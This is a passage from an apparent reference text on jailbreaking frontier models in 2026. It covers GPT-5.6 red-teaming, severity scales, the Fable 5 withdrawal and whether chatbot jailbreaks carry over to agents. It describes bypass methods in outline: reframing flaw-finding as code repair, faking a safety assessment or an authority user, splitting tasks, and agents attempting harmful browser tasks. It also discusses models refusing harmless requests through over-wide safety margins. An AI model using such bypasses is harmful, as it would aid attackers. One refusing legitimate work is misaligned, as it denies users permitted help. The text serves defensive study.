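### The GPT-5.6 tests

The tests of GPT-5.6 were larger. Four private organisations got access on June 3, 2026, and worked for more than a month. OpenAI gave them a version of its programming interface that behaved like the product but also showed the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels in real time. If the topic classifier missed a request but the safety reasoner stopped the answer, the testers could see both results and the reasoner's explanation, so they knew which layer to work on next.

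OpenAI asked outside experts to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. An attack passed the first check if it got the model to give prohibited answers to several test requests. Graders judged those answers against written criteria for cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI then tried the successful attacks on longer tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench, in which a model works through security problems as an agent. The first check is easy to run, but an attack can pass it and still be useless for a real project. OpenAI uses the longer tests to identify the attacks it most wants to block.

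OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards as the four organisations reported their findings, and says it dealt with every finding before launch. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks the organisations found or how serious they were, so readers can't tell how many adjustments the safeguards needed.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using several of the methods described earlier, including reinforcement learning. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years.

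OpenAI tested the best attack from this search on CyberGym in three ways:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, and nothing blocking it | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, against the safeguards at first | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The model kept almost all of its ability when jailbroken, so the safeguards caused nearly all of the drop from 83% to 10%. The final result of zero is little evidence of how the safeguards would handle attacks OpenAI had not seen, because OpenAI had studied this attack in order to stop it.

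The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI changed the system in response to each set of findings. The institute had the same grey-box access as the private testers, plus the wording of OpenAI's policy. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of them worked throughout long agent tasks, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that the institute had reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

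That expectation matters more than the number of fixes. If each round of repairs had blocked a whole class of attack, later rounds of testing should have taken much longer or found nothing. OpenAI published nothing showing that this happened, but the institute's attackers were also learning as they went, which would hide some of the progress.

OpenAI released the models anyway. It thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it never promised to remove them all. It aimed to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". The institute took only a few hours, which falls well short of that aim unless its speed came mainly from its skill and access. OpenAI also relies on later barriers, such as closing accounts, which are hard to test realistically when everyone knows that the attackers are invited testers.

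### Earlier and later rounds

UK AISI had already jailbroken the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them. The jailbreak also worked in conversations where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

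The biology tests of GPT-5.5 went better. Persistent expert attackers could still get the model itself to give prohibited help, but the safety reasoner caught the most serious cases, which helps show why OpenAI layers its safeguards. OpenAI also says the launch version blocked all the "identified and verified" high-severity jailbreaks from this testing. That claim covers only attacks that someone found and that OpenAI or its testers then confirmed.

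OpenAI also asked outsiders about the opposite mistake, blocking people with legitimate requests. Its Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of advisers, argued that many kinds of authorised research on software flaws should remain open to ordinary users. Its conditions were that users work on their own systems, on open-source code or in a lab, and that the model produce only things that help a defender, such as a test that a patch works. The advisers thought some more advanced work was too sensitive to open to everyone but still important for verified security teams. A test that rewards people only for breaking safeguards would push a developer towards blocking all of this legitimate work.

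Fixes can also stop working when the model changes. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from its earlier testing to make sure the new safeguards still stopped them, and started another round of attacks with its newest automated attackers. Two months later it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI had seen jailbreak resistance get worse in the two new models and had adjusted what they refuse in high-risk areas. He credits OpenAI for admitting this but describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

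### How testers score severity

Two experts can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. If a customer asks a bakery's chatbot for its secret recipe and the chatbot replies that the cake contains lemon, one expert may see a clear attempt to steal the recipe and another a harmless answer. Both are right, because one is judging the customer's request and the other is judging the chatbot's reply.

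*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, scores the user's request separately from the model's answer. Graders score the request before they read the answer, because the same request looks innocent when the answer is harmless and malicious when the answer is dangerous. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets working code only has to find a target, but one who gets an explanation of the attack also has to write the code.

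The two scores together determine whether a finding is graded critical, high or medium. The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to give for its response to count as a failure. If the request names a victim, describing a method is enough. Suppose the model writes a working program that scans for security holes. Oathout and colleagues would grade this as medium if the user wanted to check their own code, and as critical if the user had named a victim.

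Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool are scored as if the model had provided the tool in one answer. This catches some attempts to split a task, but only within one conversation. Graders also ignore cover stories, so a user's claim to be a penetration tester doesn't change the score. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, so testers write four requests on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

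This method grades a conversation, while a developer who receives a jailbreak also needs to grade the technique behind it. Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in July 2026, after it put Claude Fable 5 back on sale. Besides breadth, which the first section of this reference explained, assessors score the following:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The score goes down if many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones.
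- Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn the technique into a real attack, including how little skill with language models the attacker needs.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise this level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and record the jailbreak as informational.

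Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak with the same answer would score zero today, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell. Severity therefore depends on the date as well as the model, so an old grade can be out of date.

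A technique scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work, or if a trusted person reported it and kept it secret, and it gets the full score once it is public. Jailbreaks that invited testers find before release will therefore tend to score low for discoverability until somebody leaks or rediscovers them. That makes sense if the grade is for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes the grade less useful for comparing the safeguards of two models, since the more secretive tester's findings would look less serious.

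Developers don't yet share a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, so the word "severe" can mean different things in two companies' reports. Anthropic is working on its draft scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and OpenAI said in September that it was developing a common rating system with industry partners.

### Is it taking experts longer?

The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Progress would be better measured by how much work each jailbreak takes, which the institute says has increased for certain models and kinds of request.

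Davies gave the best-known figures in his talk, after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. His team needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another that came out six months later, a roughly fortyfold increase. Breaking the first model was quick partly because the team used a public attack it already knew. Much of the increase may therefore have come from the second model's resistance to known attacks. That resistance is still useful, because those are the attacks most people would try.

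Davies credits the improvement to companies' investment in classifiers and special training, and doubts that models become much safer just by getting smarter. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, models that scored higher on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, were only slightly harder to break. The team took about 30 minutes to break the latest models from some developers and about five hours to break those from others.

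The 2026 results don't continue the trend. UK AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, and "hours" for many of the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. The figures aren't good enough to show that progress stopped at about six or seven hours. Both 2026 figures are for cybersecurity, but Davies doesn't name the two models in his comparison or the subject of the requests. He showed that the subject alone can change the time from hours to minutes.

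The attackers have also changed. Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improve, and he expects this to continue. The recorded time begins when the team starts work on a new model, so it leaves out the months spent building tools such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. If attackers and safeguards improve at the same pace, the recorded hours stay level even though models have become far harder to jailbreak without those tools. Davies calls the measure "pretty rough". A fairer measure would also include attacks on each new model by a team with fixed skills and tools, to show how much the safeguards alone had changed.

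### What privileged access does to the results

Testers who can see inside the safeguards should find more, because they spend less time guessing. The Boundary Point search needed hundreds of thousands of queries because each one revealed so little. Someone who can read why the safety reasoner blocked an attempt may learn as much from a handful of failures. Developers have a good reason to share this information, because it partly makes up for the testers' lack of time. A few teams have only weeks to find what a patient attacker might find over many months.

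It also means the results overstate how quickly an ordinary attacker could do the same. The attackers who succeeded "within hours" were some of the world's most experienced, and they used signals that no customer gets. In the same month that OpenAI published UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.6, FAR.AI announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards had held against FAR.AI's tests, which it ran through the commercial API.

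Access may not account for all of that difference, because FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, while the institute's experts could adapt theirs after every failure. A developer could measure the effect of access by having two equally skilled teams attack the same system, one of them using ordinary accounts, and comparing how long they take. OpenAI's report includes no such comparison for GPT-5.6, so outsiders can't tell how long an expert with an ordinary account would have needed.

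Access affects how hard a jailbreak is to find much more than how hard it is to use. The testers' version of GPT-5.6 behaved like the product, so until OpenAI fixed it, a jailbreak that worked there should also have worked for any customer who had the text, even one who couldn't see the classifier labels. A developer would therefore be wrong to dismiss a finding because the tester had help, since the vulnerability is real. The help is a reason to doubt that the hours testers took show how long an attacker would need, and perhaps to lower the discoverability score.

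### Who decides what happens to a finding

Outsiders can report a jailbreak, but the developer decides what to do about it. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, set the timetable for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act. The two also argue that a company has a reason to play down a jailbreak, because it likes to advertise that its model withstood outside testing.

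Both men find jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from the changes they want, and OpenAI did publish UK AISI's unflattering results. Their complaint still matters, because OpenAI says it dealt with every finding from the four private organisations, and outsiders can't check that without knowing what the findings were.

Secrecy is sensible while a jailbreak still works, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to secrecy agreements that continue after the developer has fixed the problem. They propose that testers keep prompts and harmful answers secret but be free to describe their work in general terms after the fix or a set period. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria and let testers appeal to an independent expert.

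The US government reportedly forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline within days of its launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak. When the model returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. The programme doesn't pay, but anyone can take part without signing a secrecy agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies what they find, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reported that the company also promised selected government partners more early access to future models that are significantly more capable. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks is still open only to people the company has accepted, and they need its consent to discuss even the jailbreaks it has already fixed.

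## Why do some jailbreaks surface only after release?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after invited testers had spent thousands of hours attacking it. Three days later, the US government forced the company to withdraw the model because of a reported jailbreak. This is the best-documented case of a jailbreak that surfaced after release, although Anthropic has always maintained that the jailbreak was minor.

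### From launch to withdrawal and back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that protect important software. Fable 5 was for everyone, so its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

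Davies, who leads the institute's red team, wrote on launch day that his team had needed only a few hours to build a jailbreak that worked on single questions, according to a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). After two more days, the jailbreak also worked on some multi-step agent tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about one of the most serious attacks on Fable 5 before launch. It released the model anyway because it expected any remaining universal jailbreak to be slow and costly enough to develop that Anthropic could catch the attacker before they used it widely.

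Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a different way around the safeguards. They gave Fable 5 some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers turned its repairs into scripts for testing the patches. This account comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the researchers' unpublished report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws.

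On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next afternoon, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening.

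The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Two accounts of one bypass

The government did not publish its order or its reasons at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The fullest public statement from an official came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He did not describe its findings. David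 Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the model or withdraw it, and that the chief executive had declined. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration wasn't worried about other companies' models because they were less capable than Mythos.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, describes a narrow jailbreak that found a few minor, already known flaws. In a fuller account on June 30, the company said that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the reported flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5,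 could write the same demonstration.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous. The tests provide weaker evidence about the technique, because known and planted flaws are a poor way to find out what only Fable 5 can do. Someone would have to try the technique on flaws that other models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it doesn't describe such a test, and the government has published no evidence that the technique did. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own testing body, consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a 90-minute deadline.

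About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that many models could already do such work. Moussouris signed it, but she notes that the other signers hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore better evidence of what defenders need than of how serious the jailbreak was. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

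### Too few testers and too little time

The simplest explanation for late discoveries is that a released model has far more people attacking it, for much longer. Suppose a certain jailbreak takes an average of 10,000 hours of skilled work to find, and each hour has the same chance of finding it. The chance that testers miss it in H hours is

P(miss) = e^(−H/10,000)

If each hour of testing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular jailbreak, testers who spend 2,000 hours before release have an 82% chance of missing it. If 20,000 people then spend five hours each on the released model, the chance that all of them miss it is about 1 in 22,000. This is true even if the two groups are equally skilled.

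This probably explains some late discoveries, but it fits the Fable 5 case badly. Amazon reported its bypass within two days of the launch, so finding it didn't take months or a large crowd. Differences in what people were looking for seem more important. Anthropic judged its safeguards mainly by whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak. An earlier Anthropic program, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for one. A tester who wants that reward has little reason to look for a trick that unlocks only one kind of request.

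Some jailbreaks also surface only after release because they use methods that had not been invented when the model was tested. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI published in February 2026, beat classifiers that were already protecting products.

Developers can also use fewer testers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI could test Mythos 5 but not its successor, Mythos 5.1.

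### What a clean test result rules out

Even if every attack in a test fails, some attacks of the same kind may still work. For n independent, random attempts, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 attempts, p is about 0.3%, the limit behind FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate. FAR.AI's building blocks combine in more than a hundred million ways, so at 0.3% a model could have more than 300,000 working jailbreaks, and one in twenty random tests of 1,000 combinations would still find none. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success. An automated search could make that many attempts, but the result would apply only to the attacks it could build.

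Skilled attackers can do much better than random choice. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the combinations chosen by FAR.AI's expert were about 26 times as likely to be universal jailbreaks as random ones. If the same ratio held on a model where 0.3% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, nearly 8% of the expert's would be.

None of the expert's 500 combinations worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If we treat the 500 as a random sample of what the expert would try, then by the same formula this expert's success rate is at most about 0.6%. That limit doesn't apply to another expert, who may have ideas that this one never had.

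Rare failures also become likely when a model has many users. If one prohibited request in a million gets through by chance, testers who make 10,000 such requests have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Ten million prohibited requests from the public would produce about ten failures.

### Repairing one attack at a time

The quickest way to deal with a reported jailbreak is to train a classifier to recognise it. Anthropic did this with the Amazon technique, but its 99% figure applies to that technique, and it gave no figure for variations. Moussouris had argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders make the same request for good reasons. The new classifier did block the reported technique, but it also raised more false alarms, as we would expect from her argument.

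UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had responded to earlier ones, which is better evidence that repairs can be too narrow. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds protection and then tries the jailbreak again. This retest confirms that the reported version no longer works, but a slightly different one might still succeed.

Some evidence points the other way. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tests its whole collection on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Fable 5's withdrawal cut its test short, so 11 is a minimum. This large drop suggests real progress, but testing known attacks can't show whether Anthropic has blocked whole classes of attack or only familiar examples. A better test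 would be for outsiders to develop many variations on a new jailbreak, give the developer only half of them, and try the other half after the developer has made its repairs.

### A product that differs from the tested version

Developers often change their safeguards in the last days before a launch, partly because testers have found problems. After UK AISI jailbroke an earlier version of GPT-5.5, it couldn't check OpenAI's repairs because the version it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI says the final version blocked every confirmed high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside tests. OpenAI had therefore checked the final version against known attacks, but UK AISI never got to try to jailbreak it.

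There is no public evidence that anyone later jailbroke GPT-5.5 because of this gap, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra was missing refusals, which shows that the risk is real. Safeguards also keep changing after launch. Fable 5 came back in July with a different classifier from the one that outsiders had attacked in May and June, and Anthropic plans to keep adjusting it to reduce false alarms. CAISI tested both versions, but the original test results become less relevant to the current product with each change.

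### Attacks that were already public

Some jailbreaks work after release because the developer never blocked a known attack. A clear example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that FAR.AI tested in May 2026. It refused every harmful request made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request. According to *Security Stress Test*, this took about 15 minutes of work.

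FAR.AI also developed two attacks. One used an invented user with special authority, and the other put a false safety assessment at the start of the model's answer. They took 45 and 150 minutes to develop, and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack. Finding these weaknesses didn't require a huge crowd, and trying the old model's best-known jailbreaks on the new one would have exposed the first of them in an afternoon.

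A developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working. That doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's case, because FAR.AI ran its attacks through DeepSeek's own commercial service, where the company could add classifiers around the model at any time.

Anthropic may have had a smaller version of the same problem, since 0DIN had all 11 of its working jailbreaks before Fable 5 came out. Hall doesn't say how harmful the answers were, and 0DIN benefits when jailbreaks seem important. He also attributes the government's order to a different jailbreak that had spread on social media, while Anthropic and most press reports attribute it to Amazon's.

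### Disagreement over what counts

The jailbreak Hall has in mind came from a well-known attacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. Soon after the launch, he posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently helping with subjects such as explosives and hacking. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that another model had written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic also said that he had got past the model's conversational refusals but not the separate classifiers that protect against the worst risks. By Anthropic's standard, there was no jailbreak, but OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 could have counted some of these as successes because it counts prompts that get past the model's own refusals.

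The Amazon case involves a similar disagreement. Anthropic intends to block the discovery of a flaw only if other widely available models would miss it. But Fable 5's safety margin also covers many harmless requests, so the model refused to review the code. Someone who saw the model refuse a request and then do much the same work when it was described differently could reasonably call that a bypass. A wide safety margin makes such discoveries more common because more of the requests the model refuses are harmless.

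Testers can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on how to measure severity before they begin. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes four measures. Three are close to Anthropic's and cover how many requests a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are and how many people can get hold of it. The fourth, "depth", is whether it works on a single question, a longer conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably score higher than Amazon's on depth and on the range of requests. If so, the government withdrew the model over the less serious of two jailbreaks that were public or known to officials by June 12.

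### Can any filter be complete?

Two papers from 2023 argue that some jailbreaks will always exist. Wolf and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the badly behaved source, and α is its share of the mixture before the conversation starts. Training can make α very small. But a prompt that looks more like the work of the bad source raises the odds that the bad source will also write the answer. If each sentence multiplies those odds by e^β on average, then after n sentences they are roughly

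α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

If α is one in a million and each sentence the attacker writes doubles the odds of the bad source, the two sources are about equally likely after 20 sentences, and the bad one is about a thousand times more likely after 30. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences. This is a good reason to doubt that training can ever be enough if it only makes bad behaviour rarer.

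The result holds only if the model behaves like such a mixture, each sentence keeps shifting the odds, and the attacker can write as much as necessary with nothing outside the model to stop them. Commercial products limit the length of prompts, run separate classifiers and close accounts, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to them. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and finding it might take far longer than any attacker has.

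In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues study filters outside the model. Two of their arguments generalise existing attacks. A filter can't judge an encrypted answer without the key, and it can't catch a harmful task that has been split up if it judges each part separately. A third argument uses a result from computer science that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will behave in a certain way. A filter therefore can't reliably recognise every harmful program a model might write.

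These arguments assume that the filter judges the text alone, that the model can follow the attacker's instructions, and that the attacker can decode or assemble the results. Monitoring the model's activations could weaken the argument about encryption but would do little against splitting. Restricting the model to an approved list of answers would avoid most of these problems but also remove most of the reasons for using a chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, where controlling who can do what matters as much as inspecting content.

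CNAS argues more simply that a classifier learns the boundary between allowed and prohibited text from examples, so it will always misclassify some text. It also notes that good defences can still make successful attacks very rare. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't expect to eliminate universal jailbreaks. In practice, security depends on how much effort an attack takes and whether the developer notices it in time, neither of which can be determined from the theorems.

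### Is red-teaming theatre?

Companies may use testing to look careful even if it can't find everything. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research and recent industry cases and found little agreement about what red-teaming means or what it should achieve. They accept that it can help companies protect their models, but say that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

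Practitioners acknowledge some of these limits. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes the practice as only a small part of the tools that AI safety needs and criticizes its focus on technical flaws in models. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current methods. The team's approach is to imitate real attacks on complete products instead of measuring a model by itself, which would also reduce the difference between the tested system and the one on sale.

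Testing produced some useful results in 2026. SecureBio found a serious fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI corrected it before release. The companies also published findings from UK AISI that embarrassed them.

The charge is more convincing about how companies use the test results. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although the institute couldn't check the last repairs, and Anthropic released Fable 5 although the institute had already jailbroken it on single questions. Both companies' main reason was that other safeguards would limit the damage. But if a company doesn't say beforehand which results would delay a launch, outsiders can't tell whether the testing could have changed its decision. Anthropic's mention of thousands of hours of testing has the same weakness, since it indicates how much effort testers made but very little about which attacks they covered.

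### Catching what testing missed

Bounties give outsiders a reason to report a jailbreak to the developer instead of selling or publishing it. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI opened a bounty with GPT-5.5 for researchers it invited or whose applications it accepted. The bounty is for universal jailbreaks, so a narrow finding like Amazon's would not qualify, though Anthropic's unpaid HackerOne programme would accept it.

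Researchers also need to know that a company won't punish them for looking for jailbreaks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) notes that companies' terms of service often forbid the methods this research requires, so researchers acting in good faith risk account suspension or legal action. The paper asks companies to promise not to sue these researchers and to protect their accounts from suspension. Protecting accounts is harder, because a researcher looking for a jailbreak triggers the same flags as a criminal. Registering researchers in advance would help, but it would exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident.

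A jailbreak report is useful only if someone acts on it quickly. Anthropic took about two and a half weeks to bring Fable 5 back with its new classifier, though negotiations took up much of that time. It has since set up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promises to start putting temporary protections in place against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

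CNAS wants the government to have a standing process too, in which officials would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and choose a response that matches the danger. In June, while Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic and the government were still arguing about whether other models gave the same answers. Such a process could have settled that question within days.

Account enforcement works even when nobody reports the jailbreak. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. The records should also let it search the previous month for other people who used a newly discovered technique. After Pliny's claim, the company reviewed recent usage and said it found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards. Customers with confidential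 work have to accept a month of storage, which Anthropic admits is a real drawback.

Vetted access, such as Anthropic's programme for Mythos 5, deals with requests that no classifier can judge from the text. OpenAI sometimes prompts users whose activity raises concern to apply for its own vetted programme, which gives legitimate security researchers an alternative to disguising their requests. Companies and governments still have to agree on whom to trust. Herrera and Nolan report that before Fable 5's launch, the administration had approved 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, but the episode had already damaged officials' trust in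 Anthropic by the time they received Amazon's report.

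## Do jailbreaks written for chatbots work on agents?

Many jailbreaks written for chatbots also work on agents, usually after small changes. In most published tests, models were easier to misuse as agents than as chatbots even without a jailbreak. But an attack on an agent can fail at more points. A jailbroken chatbot only has to give one harmful answer, while a jailbroken agent may have to take hundreds of steps, any of which could trigger a refusal or a monitor, and then produce something that works.

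Suppose the bakery replaces its chatbot with an agent that can open files and send email. A rival asks it to find the lemon cake recipe, scale it up for a factory and send it to a private address. To succeed, the agent has to agree to start, keep going when it opens a file marked "confidential" and when it writes the email, and get the quantities right. If it agrees 80% of the time, finishes half of the tasks it starts and does 90% of those properly, the rival gets a usable recipe 36% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). A study that measured only whether the agent agreed would report a success rate of 80%.

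### Agents refuse less than chatbots

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks for an agent that controls a web browser and paired each with a chat version. The chat version of one task asks for an email that would trick someone into revealing their social security number, and the browser version asks the agent to write the email to a particular address. Most tasks ran on imitation websites so that nothing reached real people. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent.

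Browser access weakened other models' safeguards much less. As agents, Claude 3 Opus attempted 11% of the tasks and Llama 3.1 attempted 10%.

Three other studies made similar comparisons. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave ten harmful requests to GPT-4o as a chatbot and as a web agent. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, that an agent has to carry out with simulated tools. Many of the tasks also have chat versions. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for malicious programs, both directly and through an agent that can write and run code. None of the results in this table involved a jailbreak.

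| Study | Model | What the study counted | As a chatbot | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o | Attempted the harmful task | 12% | 74% |
| Chiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Did not clearly refuse | 0% | 46.7% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | GPT-4o | Did not refuse | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Did not refuse | 4.5% | 11.4% |
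| Saha and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Produced harmful code | 43.4% | 63.8% |
| Saha and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Produced harmful code | 34.1% | 15.0% |

The gap for GPT-4o ranges from 23 to 62 percentage points, depending on the tasks and on what the researchers counted, so no single figure measures the general risk of turning a chatbot into an agent.

The coding study is the source of an often repeated claim that putting a model in an agent multiplies the attack success rate by 1.6. That number is the average of seven ratios, which run from 0.44 for GPT-4.1 to 2.33 for Qwen3-235B. The average success rate rises from 31% to 45%, a factor of about 1.4. GPT-4.1's rate fell partly because the model often stopped to ask a question, and the automated test had nobody to answer.

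The 1.6 figure comes from openly malicious requests with no jailbreak technique. It is evidence that coding agents refuse less, but it doesn't show whether chatbot jailbreaks carry over to them. Surveys have made this unclear. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) puts the figure in the same sentence as a 75% success rate, which comes from a separate test where the agent had to complete a half-written malicious project. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark as combining agents with jailbreak prompts.

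### Why an agent refuses less

Chiang and colleagues tried to find the cause by turning a chatbot into an agent one part at a time. They ran each of their ten requests three times at every stage and counted how many of the 30 runs ended in a clear refusal:

| Setup | Clear refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a chatbot | 30 |
| With the user's goal copied into the system prompt | 28 |
| Also choosing one action at a time | 22 |
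| Also seeing web pages and a record of its past actions (the full agent) | 16 |

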